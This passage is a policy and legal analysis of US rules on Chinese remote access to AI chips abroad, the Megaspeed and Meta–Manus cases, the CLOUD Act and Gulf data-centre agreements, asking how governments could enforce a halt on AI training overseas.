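In November BIS announced that the 2023 rule had always covered some renting. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the bureau's explanation that "for an entity" includes shipments made on a Chinese company's behalf. A shipment qualifies if the Chinese company is the real purchaser or the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the computing capacity. On this reading, a supplier that sold servers to a Malaysian data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese tenant would take 60% of them, needed a licence. BIS advised companies in that position to report themselves.

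The words "for an entity" can be read this way. If a Chinese company takes a long lease on a whole building of new servers, it looks very much as though someone bought them for that company. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and exporters had little reason to guess that the threshold was 50%. BIS had also pressed Congress to pass Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been less urgent if the bureau already had the power.

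The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Senators were then also considering proposals to track chips, let Congress review licences for sales to China, and compel allies to match American restrictions. If the Senate does not pass the bill before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and Lawler or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

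### The rule of 16 November 2026

The administration then acted without Congress. On 16 November, BIS released an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS's own announcement attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

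The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending an advanced chip, or a server containing one, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. Those are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The new control applies wherever the foreign data centre is, so it covers Norway as well as Malaysia.

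Data centre operators may also need a licence. If an operator imports chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, it must get authorisation for the change. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

A supplier cannot avoid the duty by not asking. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS now expects the supplier to collect the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company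 counts as a Chinese customer for this purpose, as does a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

One exemption could matter a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance because both run very large systems that rank or suggest products and content. Suppliers that file a report need no licence for a data centre that provides computing power only for such "commercial recommender systems". Under this exemption, ByteDance could rent American chips in Malaysia to choose which videos to show people, but not to train a model that writes or draws.

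### How large is 12 million units?

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure BIS uses to compare chips. For a single chip, the figure is roughly the number of calculations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, manages about 989.5 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives 15,832 units. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a customer with 758 H100s is over the line. National Law Review arrives at the same number, and gives figures for other hardware:

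| Hardware | Units each | Number needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

BIS counts together all the chips that covered companies can use in one data centre, or in several that operate as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting such a system between buildings. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

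Whether the Malaysian rental of 2025 exceeded the limit depends on the type of chip. If the 300 servers held 2,400 H100s, they had about 38 million units, more than three times the limit. If they held 2,400 of the older A100s, rated at 4,992 units each, they had 11.98 million, just under the limit.

The limit applies to the computing power available at one time, not to how long a customer may use it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips with the same rating as the H100 under this measure. A cluster of 757 such chips would need around five months for the same run. The company used many more hours on earlier experiments, and newer models generally need far more computing, so the threshold seriously hinders the training of frontier models. Customers can still train smaller models and refine existing ones.

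### Ninety days, and five countries

Data centres that provided this much power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and can add others. It will look at how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

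Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this second requirement, as long as the supplier reports the shipments every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must include the parties and their parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Suppliers must file by the first business day of the following month. These reports should give BIS a fairly current record of new chips that American companies install in the five countries, but they do not cover the rental of chips already there.

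### Has BIS turned a service into an export?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of this. BIS's earlier advice to cloud providers and its support for the Remote Access Security Act suggest that it had the same doubt.

BIS has a better argument here than it had against Anthropic, because physical chips did leave the United States. The Export Administration Regulations already count a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer, even if its owner stays the same. An operator that switches from serving Malaysian hospitals to serving a Chinese AI developer has arguably made such a change. Licences can also set conditions on remote use. In January 2026, when the United States set terms for selling some advanced chips to China itself, a rule in the Federal Register required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

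The argument is weakest for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. Their chips have arrived and their use has not changed, so it is hard to find an export or transfer for BIS to license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing operator would be breaking. This may be why BIS threatens to cut those operators off from future chips. It can do that without proving that renting is an export, and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon struggle to compete.

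The text of the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Texas, because chips that stay in the United States have never been exported.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. While officials debated renting, American investigators were looking into the company on suspicion that it had diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Diversion would have broken export law under any reading of the 2023 rule. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

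The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the investigation on 16 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The departments announced no charges and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

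The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had little to do with the limits of American law, since BIS could have told suppliers at any time that sales to Megaspeed needed a licence.

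The Megaspeed case also shows why lawful renting made smuggling harder to detect. A data centre company with Chinese customers has a commercial reason to import thousands of chips, so large orders alone don't prove smuggling. An inspector has to check whether the chips are still in the building, which requires the host state's permission.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore cooperated in the June 2025 inspection. In November 2026 its government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's own law covers false declarations, so its officials could act without enforcing American export controls or deciding whether Chinese companies should rent chips.

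Malaysia said in June 2025 that it was checking whether the company in the Wall Street Journal's report had broken any Malaysian law. The following month its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The permit rule makes it harder to move chips out of Malaysia, but it does not prevent a foreign company from using them there. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

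Power figures could be useful because chips removed from a data center no longer draw electricity there. If a company declares 10,000 H100s but uses only enough power for 2,000, an inspector has a reason to visit. Disclosing power use would do much less to enforce the American threshold, since 758 H100s with their servers draw only about one megawatt, which would be hard to notice in a large site's total. To apply the threshold, officials would need to know who the customers are.

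Malaysia and Singapore have good reasons to cooperate further. The November rule allows BIS to consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export system for countries that tolerate evasion. Both countries also want to keep their data centre industries, which depend on American chips. But some of the demand for those data centres comes from China, so they would lose customers if they fully enforced the rules.

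### If the renter were American

Suppose an American developer were renting the 300 Malaysian servers after its own government had ordered it to stop training. The November rule would not prevent the rental, because its threshold counts only customers from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. If the developer installed its own chips in Malaysia instead, the shipment would be exempt from the new licence requirement because the developer is headquartered in the United States. BIS would learn about the chips from the supplier's monthly report but could not block them under this part of the rule.

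While the developer remains American, the government hardly needs the chip rules. It can enforce the halt order against the company's directors and bank accounts at home, which it could never do with Alibaba. If the headquarters and directors moved to Singapore, the company would need a licence for new chips at its sites in the five countries, but it could still rent existing ones, because Singapore is not under an arms embargo.

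BIS could try to close that gap by adding developers under a halt order to the list of restricted customers. Sellers and data centres would already be checking who rents their chips, so they would mostly just need the new names. BIS can also send "is informed" letters under the rule, but these concern the risk of serving Chinese and other listed customers, and using one against a developer that had only moved to Singapore would be a stretch. Any new restriction would face the same doubts about BIS's authority over renting.

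The 90 days that BIS gave existing data centres would be too long for a halt order, because the developer might finish its training run first. BIS could drop the grace period, since the November rule took effect on the day it was published. A data centre that wanted to keep buying American chips would probably comply, but one with a rich enough tenant might finish the run and accept losing future supplies. Only Malaysian officials could enter the data centre and stop the run.

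The Chinese engineers could also take their model home, where their government had no objection to it. An American company that finished a forbidden model in Malaysia could not lawfully do the same if the halt order also covered deployment. It would have to serve its customers from abroad, and it would need chips there for as long as it stayed in business. That would give Washington much longer to put pressure on its suppliers and its hosts.

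## Manus: a company that moved to Singapore and was still reached by Beijing

Unlike Chinese developers that rent chips in Malaysia, Manus tried to stop being a Chinese company. The start-up makes an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks such as research or coding by itself. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, and that December it sold itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the sale, and by September Manus was independent again.

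The order forbade a transfer of ownership but did not require Manus to stop training or running a model. Manus was also far easier to move than a frontier developer, because it had about a hundred employees and relied on other companies' models.

### From Beijing to Meta

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company established in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an essay by a Chinese disputes lawyer, the founder Xiao Hong still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed since about 2023, so part of the foreign structure was in place before Manus opened to invited users in March 2025.

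That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. Press reports valued Manus at about $500 million, which the company did not confirm. American investors had a legal reason to want such companies out of China. Since January 2025, US rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by Morgan Lewis lawyers in Shanghai, explains that investors often respond by requiring start-ups to close their Chinese companies and move key staff abroad. Leaving China also made it possible for Manus to get American models and advanced chips, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

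Manus announced its move from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. By December it claimed more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and on 29 December it said it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reports that it was more than $2 billion and that the two sides reached agreement in about ten days.

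Meta said that after the deal there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus (Associated Press, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025) and that Manus would close its operations in China (Fortune, 2026). The second promise implies that Manus still had some operations there, although Morgan Lewis describes the original Chinese company as already dissolved.

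### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), said the ministry would assess the sale together with other departments. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, he said the assessment would cover the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. He mentioned data transfers only in a general reminder that companies must follow Chinese law. The Financial Times reported that officials were asking whether the move to Singapore had itself required an export licence.

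In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The two men, who were based in Singapore, went. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel inside the country.

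It is less clear that this was a formal exit ban. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, and that the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The distinction may have mattered little to the founders, since leaving after officials had advised them to stay would have been risky.

On 27 April the NDRC published a single sentence prohibiting the investment and ordering the parties to cancel the deal, without giving reasons. The closest thing to a public justification was the commerce ministry's earlier statement, repeated in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), that China supports companies' cross-border business as long as they follow Chinese law and procedures.

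### Which law reached a company in Singapore

The order came from the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment, under rules in force since January 2021. Zhou (2026) explains the review in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Foreign investors must file before they take control of a business in certain fields, including important information technology and "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of the shares or material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials may clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it, and can make the parties reverse a deal that has already closed. Nobody can appeal the decision or challenge it in a Chinese court.

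The rules cover foreign investment in China, but Meta bought a company in Singapore, and the NDRC's sentence does not explain how the rules could apply to that purchase. The explanation is probably that Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity in China that a foreigner carries out "directly or indirectly". In an ordinary indirect investment, the foreigner buys an offshore holding company that still owns a business in China. The Chambers essay suggests that officials went further and treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter.

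That reading is defensible if Manus still had a substantial business in China in December. If it did not, Meta acquired almost nothing there, and China's claim rests on where the engineers used to work. That claim resembles the American one over chips of American origin, and China has its own rules to resist such claims by other states.

China was worried about losing technology, but its catalogue of export-controlled technologies has no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or agents, according to Morgan Lewis. The entry lawyers cite most often dates from 2020 and concerns algorithms that recommend content. Zhou still thinks the export question was serious, because engineers had reportedly developed Manus's algorithms and its way of coordinating several models largely in China.

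The Data Security Law would matter if Manus had taken "important data" out of China or given Meta access to it. Zhou thinks this probably worried officials, but they have published no finding that it happened. The Beijing company might also have needed approval for an outbound investment if it had put money or intellectual property into the Singapore one.

According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny, even a proven breach of the export or data rules would not have let officials cancel the sale. Competition law would have required evidence of harm and a published, reasoned decision. The security review let the NDRC reverse the purchase without naming a controlled technology or explaining its decision.

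### What the word "project" covers

In the translation in Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, the order blocks "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and names no company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials looked past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. An order against the Beijing company might have had no effect if that company no longer existed, and one against the Singapore company would have drawn attention to the jurisdictional problem. A "project" can include the code, the team and the data, whichever company holds them.

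The wording may mean less than that. Xinhua's English report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), says that the office prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project". In this version, "project" refers to the deal and has no bearing on who owns the technology. The order names no company in either translation, so the parties have to work out what they must return.

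The broader reading would help a government halt an AI developer that moves. The American letter of June 2026 named Anthropic and two of its models, so a similar order might need to be reissued for a successor company or a renamed model. An order against a project could still apply when the work passed from one company to another, although a court would want to know how much of the original team or code must remain for it to be the same project.

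### If the founders had stayed in Singapore

China could enforce its decision only through people and companies that still had something to lose there. Morgan Lewis lists the buyer's business in China, the founders' personal and family ties, and any employees, data or customers the company still has there. It concludes that enforceability is a matter of degree.

Meta had a lot of Chinese advertising revenue to lose. Its social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies that sell abroad advertise on them heavily and accounted for about a tenth of its revenue in 2024, several times the price of Manus. Officials could have discouraged this spending, though that would have done some harm to Chinese exporters. Beijing could also put pressure on some of Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, which could help to buy the company back.

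The technology's Chinese origin gave the NDRC a reason to claim jurisdiction, but little was left in Beijing to seize.

If Xiao and Ji had not gone to Beijing, officials would have lost their direct hold on the company's two most important people. The NDRC could still have ordered the sale cancelled, and Meta might well have obeyed to protect its advertising revenue. But the founders could then have resigned in Singapore and rebuilt the product at a new company with American money. He Yadong's statement in January had warned them that an investigation was coming, but they went anyway, perhaps because they had families or other interests in China, or expected to settle the matter.

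The order worked without any action by Singaporean officials. Singapore could have refused to let a Chinese agency enforce its decision there, but the parties carried out the order themselves. The outcome still matters to Singapore. Fortune calls it a popular destination for Chinese companies that want distance from their country of origin, and the order makes moving there less useful for that purpose.

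Manus's sale, about five months after its move, set off the security review, and a developer fleeing a halt order would not need a buyer. If that developer's founders stayed out of China and its investors had no Chinese business, Beijing would have a legal claim but very little means of enforcing it. The claim could still hurt the company in the United States. Morgan Lewis warns that American regulators may take China's intervention as evidence that a relocated company remains Chinese, which could bring its investors back under the US rules.

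### What Meta could give back

Meta had begun integrating Manus's team and technology before the order arrived. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that in June Meta built a data barrier between the two companies and told staff to phase out Manus. Meta also shut Manus employees out of its internal systems and barred its own employees from using Manus for company projects, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. Meta had owned Manus for 164 days when Stan's article appeared on 11 June.

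Someone had to pay for the returned shares, and in June the founders were seeking $1 billion. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that early investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned a $2 billion buy-back. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tencent was in talks in July for the largest stake. The final terms do not seem to be public.

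In *A Note to Our Users*, published on 11 August 2026, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since the sale. They could download a copy before 23 August and load it back from 25 August. Manus said that regulators in "specific jurisdictions" required this but did not name them. The data would stay in the United States and Singapore.

On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again and run by its founding team. Within six weeks its parent company had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* does not name Benchmark among the investors. The deal may have left Manus worth more, since Bloomberg had reported a possible valuation of $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta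 deal was scrapped*.

China therefore recovered the ownership and the team, which it could identify, but not what Meta's engineers had learned from working alongside Manus for more than five months. Chinese inspectors also cannot search Meta's servers in California for leftover code. These limits matter less for a product such as Manus, whose value lies partly in a team that keeps improving it. If Meta had bought a developer with its own frontier model, one retained copy of the weights would have defeated much of the purpose of the order.

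### Ten days to sell, eight months to undo

Meta and Manus agreed on the sale in about ten days. The Chinese government prohibited it 119 days after the announcement, and the companies took another 127 days to separate. The NDRC was not slow by its own rules, which allow 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one, with extensions.

DeepSeek's own figures imply that its final training run for V3 took about 57 days, so a developer of that size could have completed two such runs between the sale of Manus and the order. A government can act faster, as the United States did when its letter took two Anthropic models offline within hours, but Anthropic was still in San Francisco.

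## American-owned data centres abroad and the Gulf agreements

China got Manus back because the people and companies involved still had something to lose in China. The US government has a stronger position when an American company runs a foreign data centre, because the operator's head office, money and directors are in the United States. An order to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle can affect a machine in Dublin or Abu Dhabi. But American law gives officials no general power to make operators switch off machines abroad, and the host state can interfere.

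### Three-quarters of the world's computing capacity

Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 foreign data centre projects to try to measure how far this kind of authority could extend. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, first with an AI search tool and then by reviewing the entries by hand, and found some in 123. Together the projects represented about $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

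| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were larger. The researchers combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government can claim some authority over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the total. The figure for AI data centres is 80%.

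The true share could be higher, since American companies accounted for about three-quarters of the investment for which the researchers could identify an operator. The amount Washington could switch off is probably smaller. The list of operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix could cut a customer's electricity, but it would not normally know what the servers were computing.

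Richardson and colleagues also distinguish a legal claim from actual control. They rank operators as Washington's second most far-reaching lever, after export controls, with the advantage that operators can act on chips already installed abroad. They expect the United States would have to negotiate its legal claims with the host countries. So far Congress has legislated mainly on access to data.

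### Microsoft's e-mails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mail account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the messages, which it stored in Dublin because it kept customers' mail near the country where they said they lived.

The government argued that the location did not matter, since Microsoft's staff could copy the messages from the United States without any agent entering Ireland. Courts had long applied the same reasoning to subpoenas. Under this control test, a company must produce documents that it has the legal right or practical ability to obtain, wherever it keeps them. The test also avoids the dispute over a subsidiary's nationality. An Irish subsidiary ran the Dublin data centre, but the court directed its order to the American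 parent and considered only what the parent could obtain.

Two judges accepted the government's argument, but a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. It applied the presumption from *Morrison* and found no sign that Congress meant the 1986 law on stored communications to apply abroad. It also held that the law focused on customers' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would occur in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the messages. Ireland had offered to consider a request for mutual legal assistance instead. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, and the justices dismissed the case as moot.

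The Act adopts the control test, so providers must preserve, back up or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. A provider can ask a judge to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia.

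If an American cloud company in Norway were hosting a forbidden training run, the Act would mostly help officials find it. They could demand records of how many chips the customer had rented, and since when. With a warrant, they might also get a copy of the stored model weights, if a judge found probable cause to think the file was evidence of a crime. If the customer had encrypted the file and kept the key, the operator could hand over only scrambled data. Either way, the original would stay in Norway and the run would continue, because nothing in the Act lets a court order a provider to stop a customer's computation.

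Officials would need another law for that. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, to forbid American companies to serve a foreign customer. That law covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American developer that rents from an American cloud company. The government would do better to order the developer to stop. A licensing law for AI training could also require cloud companies to cut off customers under a halt order, wherever the chips are.

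Operators have the technical means to cut off a customer. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services under its own terms of service, without a government order. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands. A developer with a similar warning could move its weights just as easily, but it would also have to find thousands of available chips elsewhere.

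### G42 and Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest test of control through operators, because the United States attached conditions before the chips arrived. The country's main AI company is Abu Dhabi's G42. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother.

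In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. The same year G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. The two companies also signed an unpublished security agreement, worked out with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts, but any money an arbitrator awarded would come long after a training run had finished.

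In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a much larger project, a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first large part is Stargate UAE, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said that G42 would build the site and that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

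Who owns and runs a data centre matters more than where it is. OpenAI and Oracle are American companies, so a US halt order to either would have the same force in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. That reasoning does not cover chips owned by G42, an Emirati company. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Nobody seems to have published a full account of who will own and run the chips at the new campus.

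By August 2026 Khazna, the data centre company building the site, had enclosed two buildings of 100 megawatts each and was installing equipment inside them. Its chief commercial officer said it would still hand over capacity that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). At 758 H100s per megawatt, the two buildings could power roughly 150,000 of them, more than seventy times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

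The rest of the plan is less settled. Iran named the campus as a target during its war with the United States, and *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE will replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. Splitting the campus would give American inspectors more sites to visit but would not change who operates the chips.

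### Conditions on the chips

Until July 2026, even American companies needed licences for the chips in their UAE data centres, and getting one could take months. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders know their terms only from announcements and leaks. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, and it said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia also required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. A draft rule that Commerce withdrew in early 2026 would have added on-site inspections for medium-sized buyers in any country.

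A rule of 10 July 2026 replaced much of this for the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the recipients that no longer need a licence for advanced chips:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.

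Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and the November rule on remote access kept that requirement, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a licence to install its own chips there. It could presumably rent from Amazon, although the exemption requires "all end users" to be on the list and the rule does not specify whether that includes cloud customers.

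BIS can change the list quickly. It issued the July rule without public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, and it could remove OpenAI or G42 the same way.

The table sorts the American powers over a data centre in the UAE by their effect.

| Power or condition | Effect on a run in progress | Effect on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Halt order to an American developer or operator | Stops the run, if US law authorises the order | None needed |
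| Controls on forbidden uses, such as foreign military intelligence or large-scale service to Chinese companies | Operator needs a licence to continue a forbidden use; ordinary commercial training is not one | Supplier needs a licence |
| Expiry of G42's and Core42's status in April 2027 | None | Licence needed |
| Removal of any company from the approved list | None | Licence needed |
| Matching investment in the United States | None | Reported condition of earlier licences |
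| Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 | Penalties, probably too late | Microsoft can withhold its own technology |

Controls on forbidden uses are the closest thing to a halt order for chips already installed, because a change of use can require a new licence, as National Law Review notes of the November rule. But they would not cover an Emirati company's ordinary model unless BIS added a new category, such as training above a certain size without American approval. If G42 ignored that requirement, BIS could only refuse it new chips.

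### Making G42 American

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 can avoid this problem by becoming US companies. If they do, they keep their status after 6 April 2027; otherwise they have to apply to BIS. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what counts as a US company. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export lawyers had never seen such a condition and could not tell whether incorporating in an American state would satisfy it.

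The effect of a halt order would depend heavily on the form of the change. If G42 only registered a parent company in Delaware, Washington could address an order to that parent because it would be an American company. But the subsidiaries would probably remain Emirati, and an American court could do little to managers who lived in Abu Dhabi. A majority sale to American investors, with directors and bank accounts in the United States, would make G42 roughly as exposed to an order as OpenAI is.

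The Hindustan Times reported that Emirati officials have indicated they plan such a sale, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September 2026. June Park, a political economist, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), she said the "gray area will continue to exist" as long as the United States sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk. G42 said only that it would comply with all applicable requirements.

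Saudi Arabia has no comparable list of approved companies. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, still needs licences to buy chips, so Washington can refuse each new order. In November 2025, Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. The United States could order xAI to stop a run there, but it would have no such authority over Humain's own models. The kingdom has also drafted a law on data embassies that would let foreign law govern certain data centres on its soil.

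### The limit on computing abroad that BIS never enforced

Only one American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), has tried to limit how much computing power American companies could place abroad. The Biden administration published it in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Australia, could import advanced chips with almost no restriction. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could import none. Most other countries, including the UAE, faced caps on chip imports.

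A large cloud company could get approval to build above the caps if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one capped country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE, which is still enough for a large training run. The limits would have kept most of the industry within reach of American and allied governments, but they would not have stopped one determined project from training abroad.

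The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, covering unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Nobody could send those weights to an arms-embargoed country. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule extended American jurisdiction to covered weights worldwide through an expanded foreign direct product rule. That would have solved one problem with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which could not cover a successor model that a developer trained abroad from the start.

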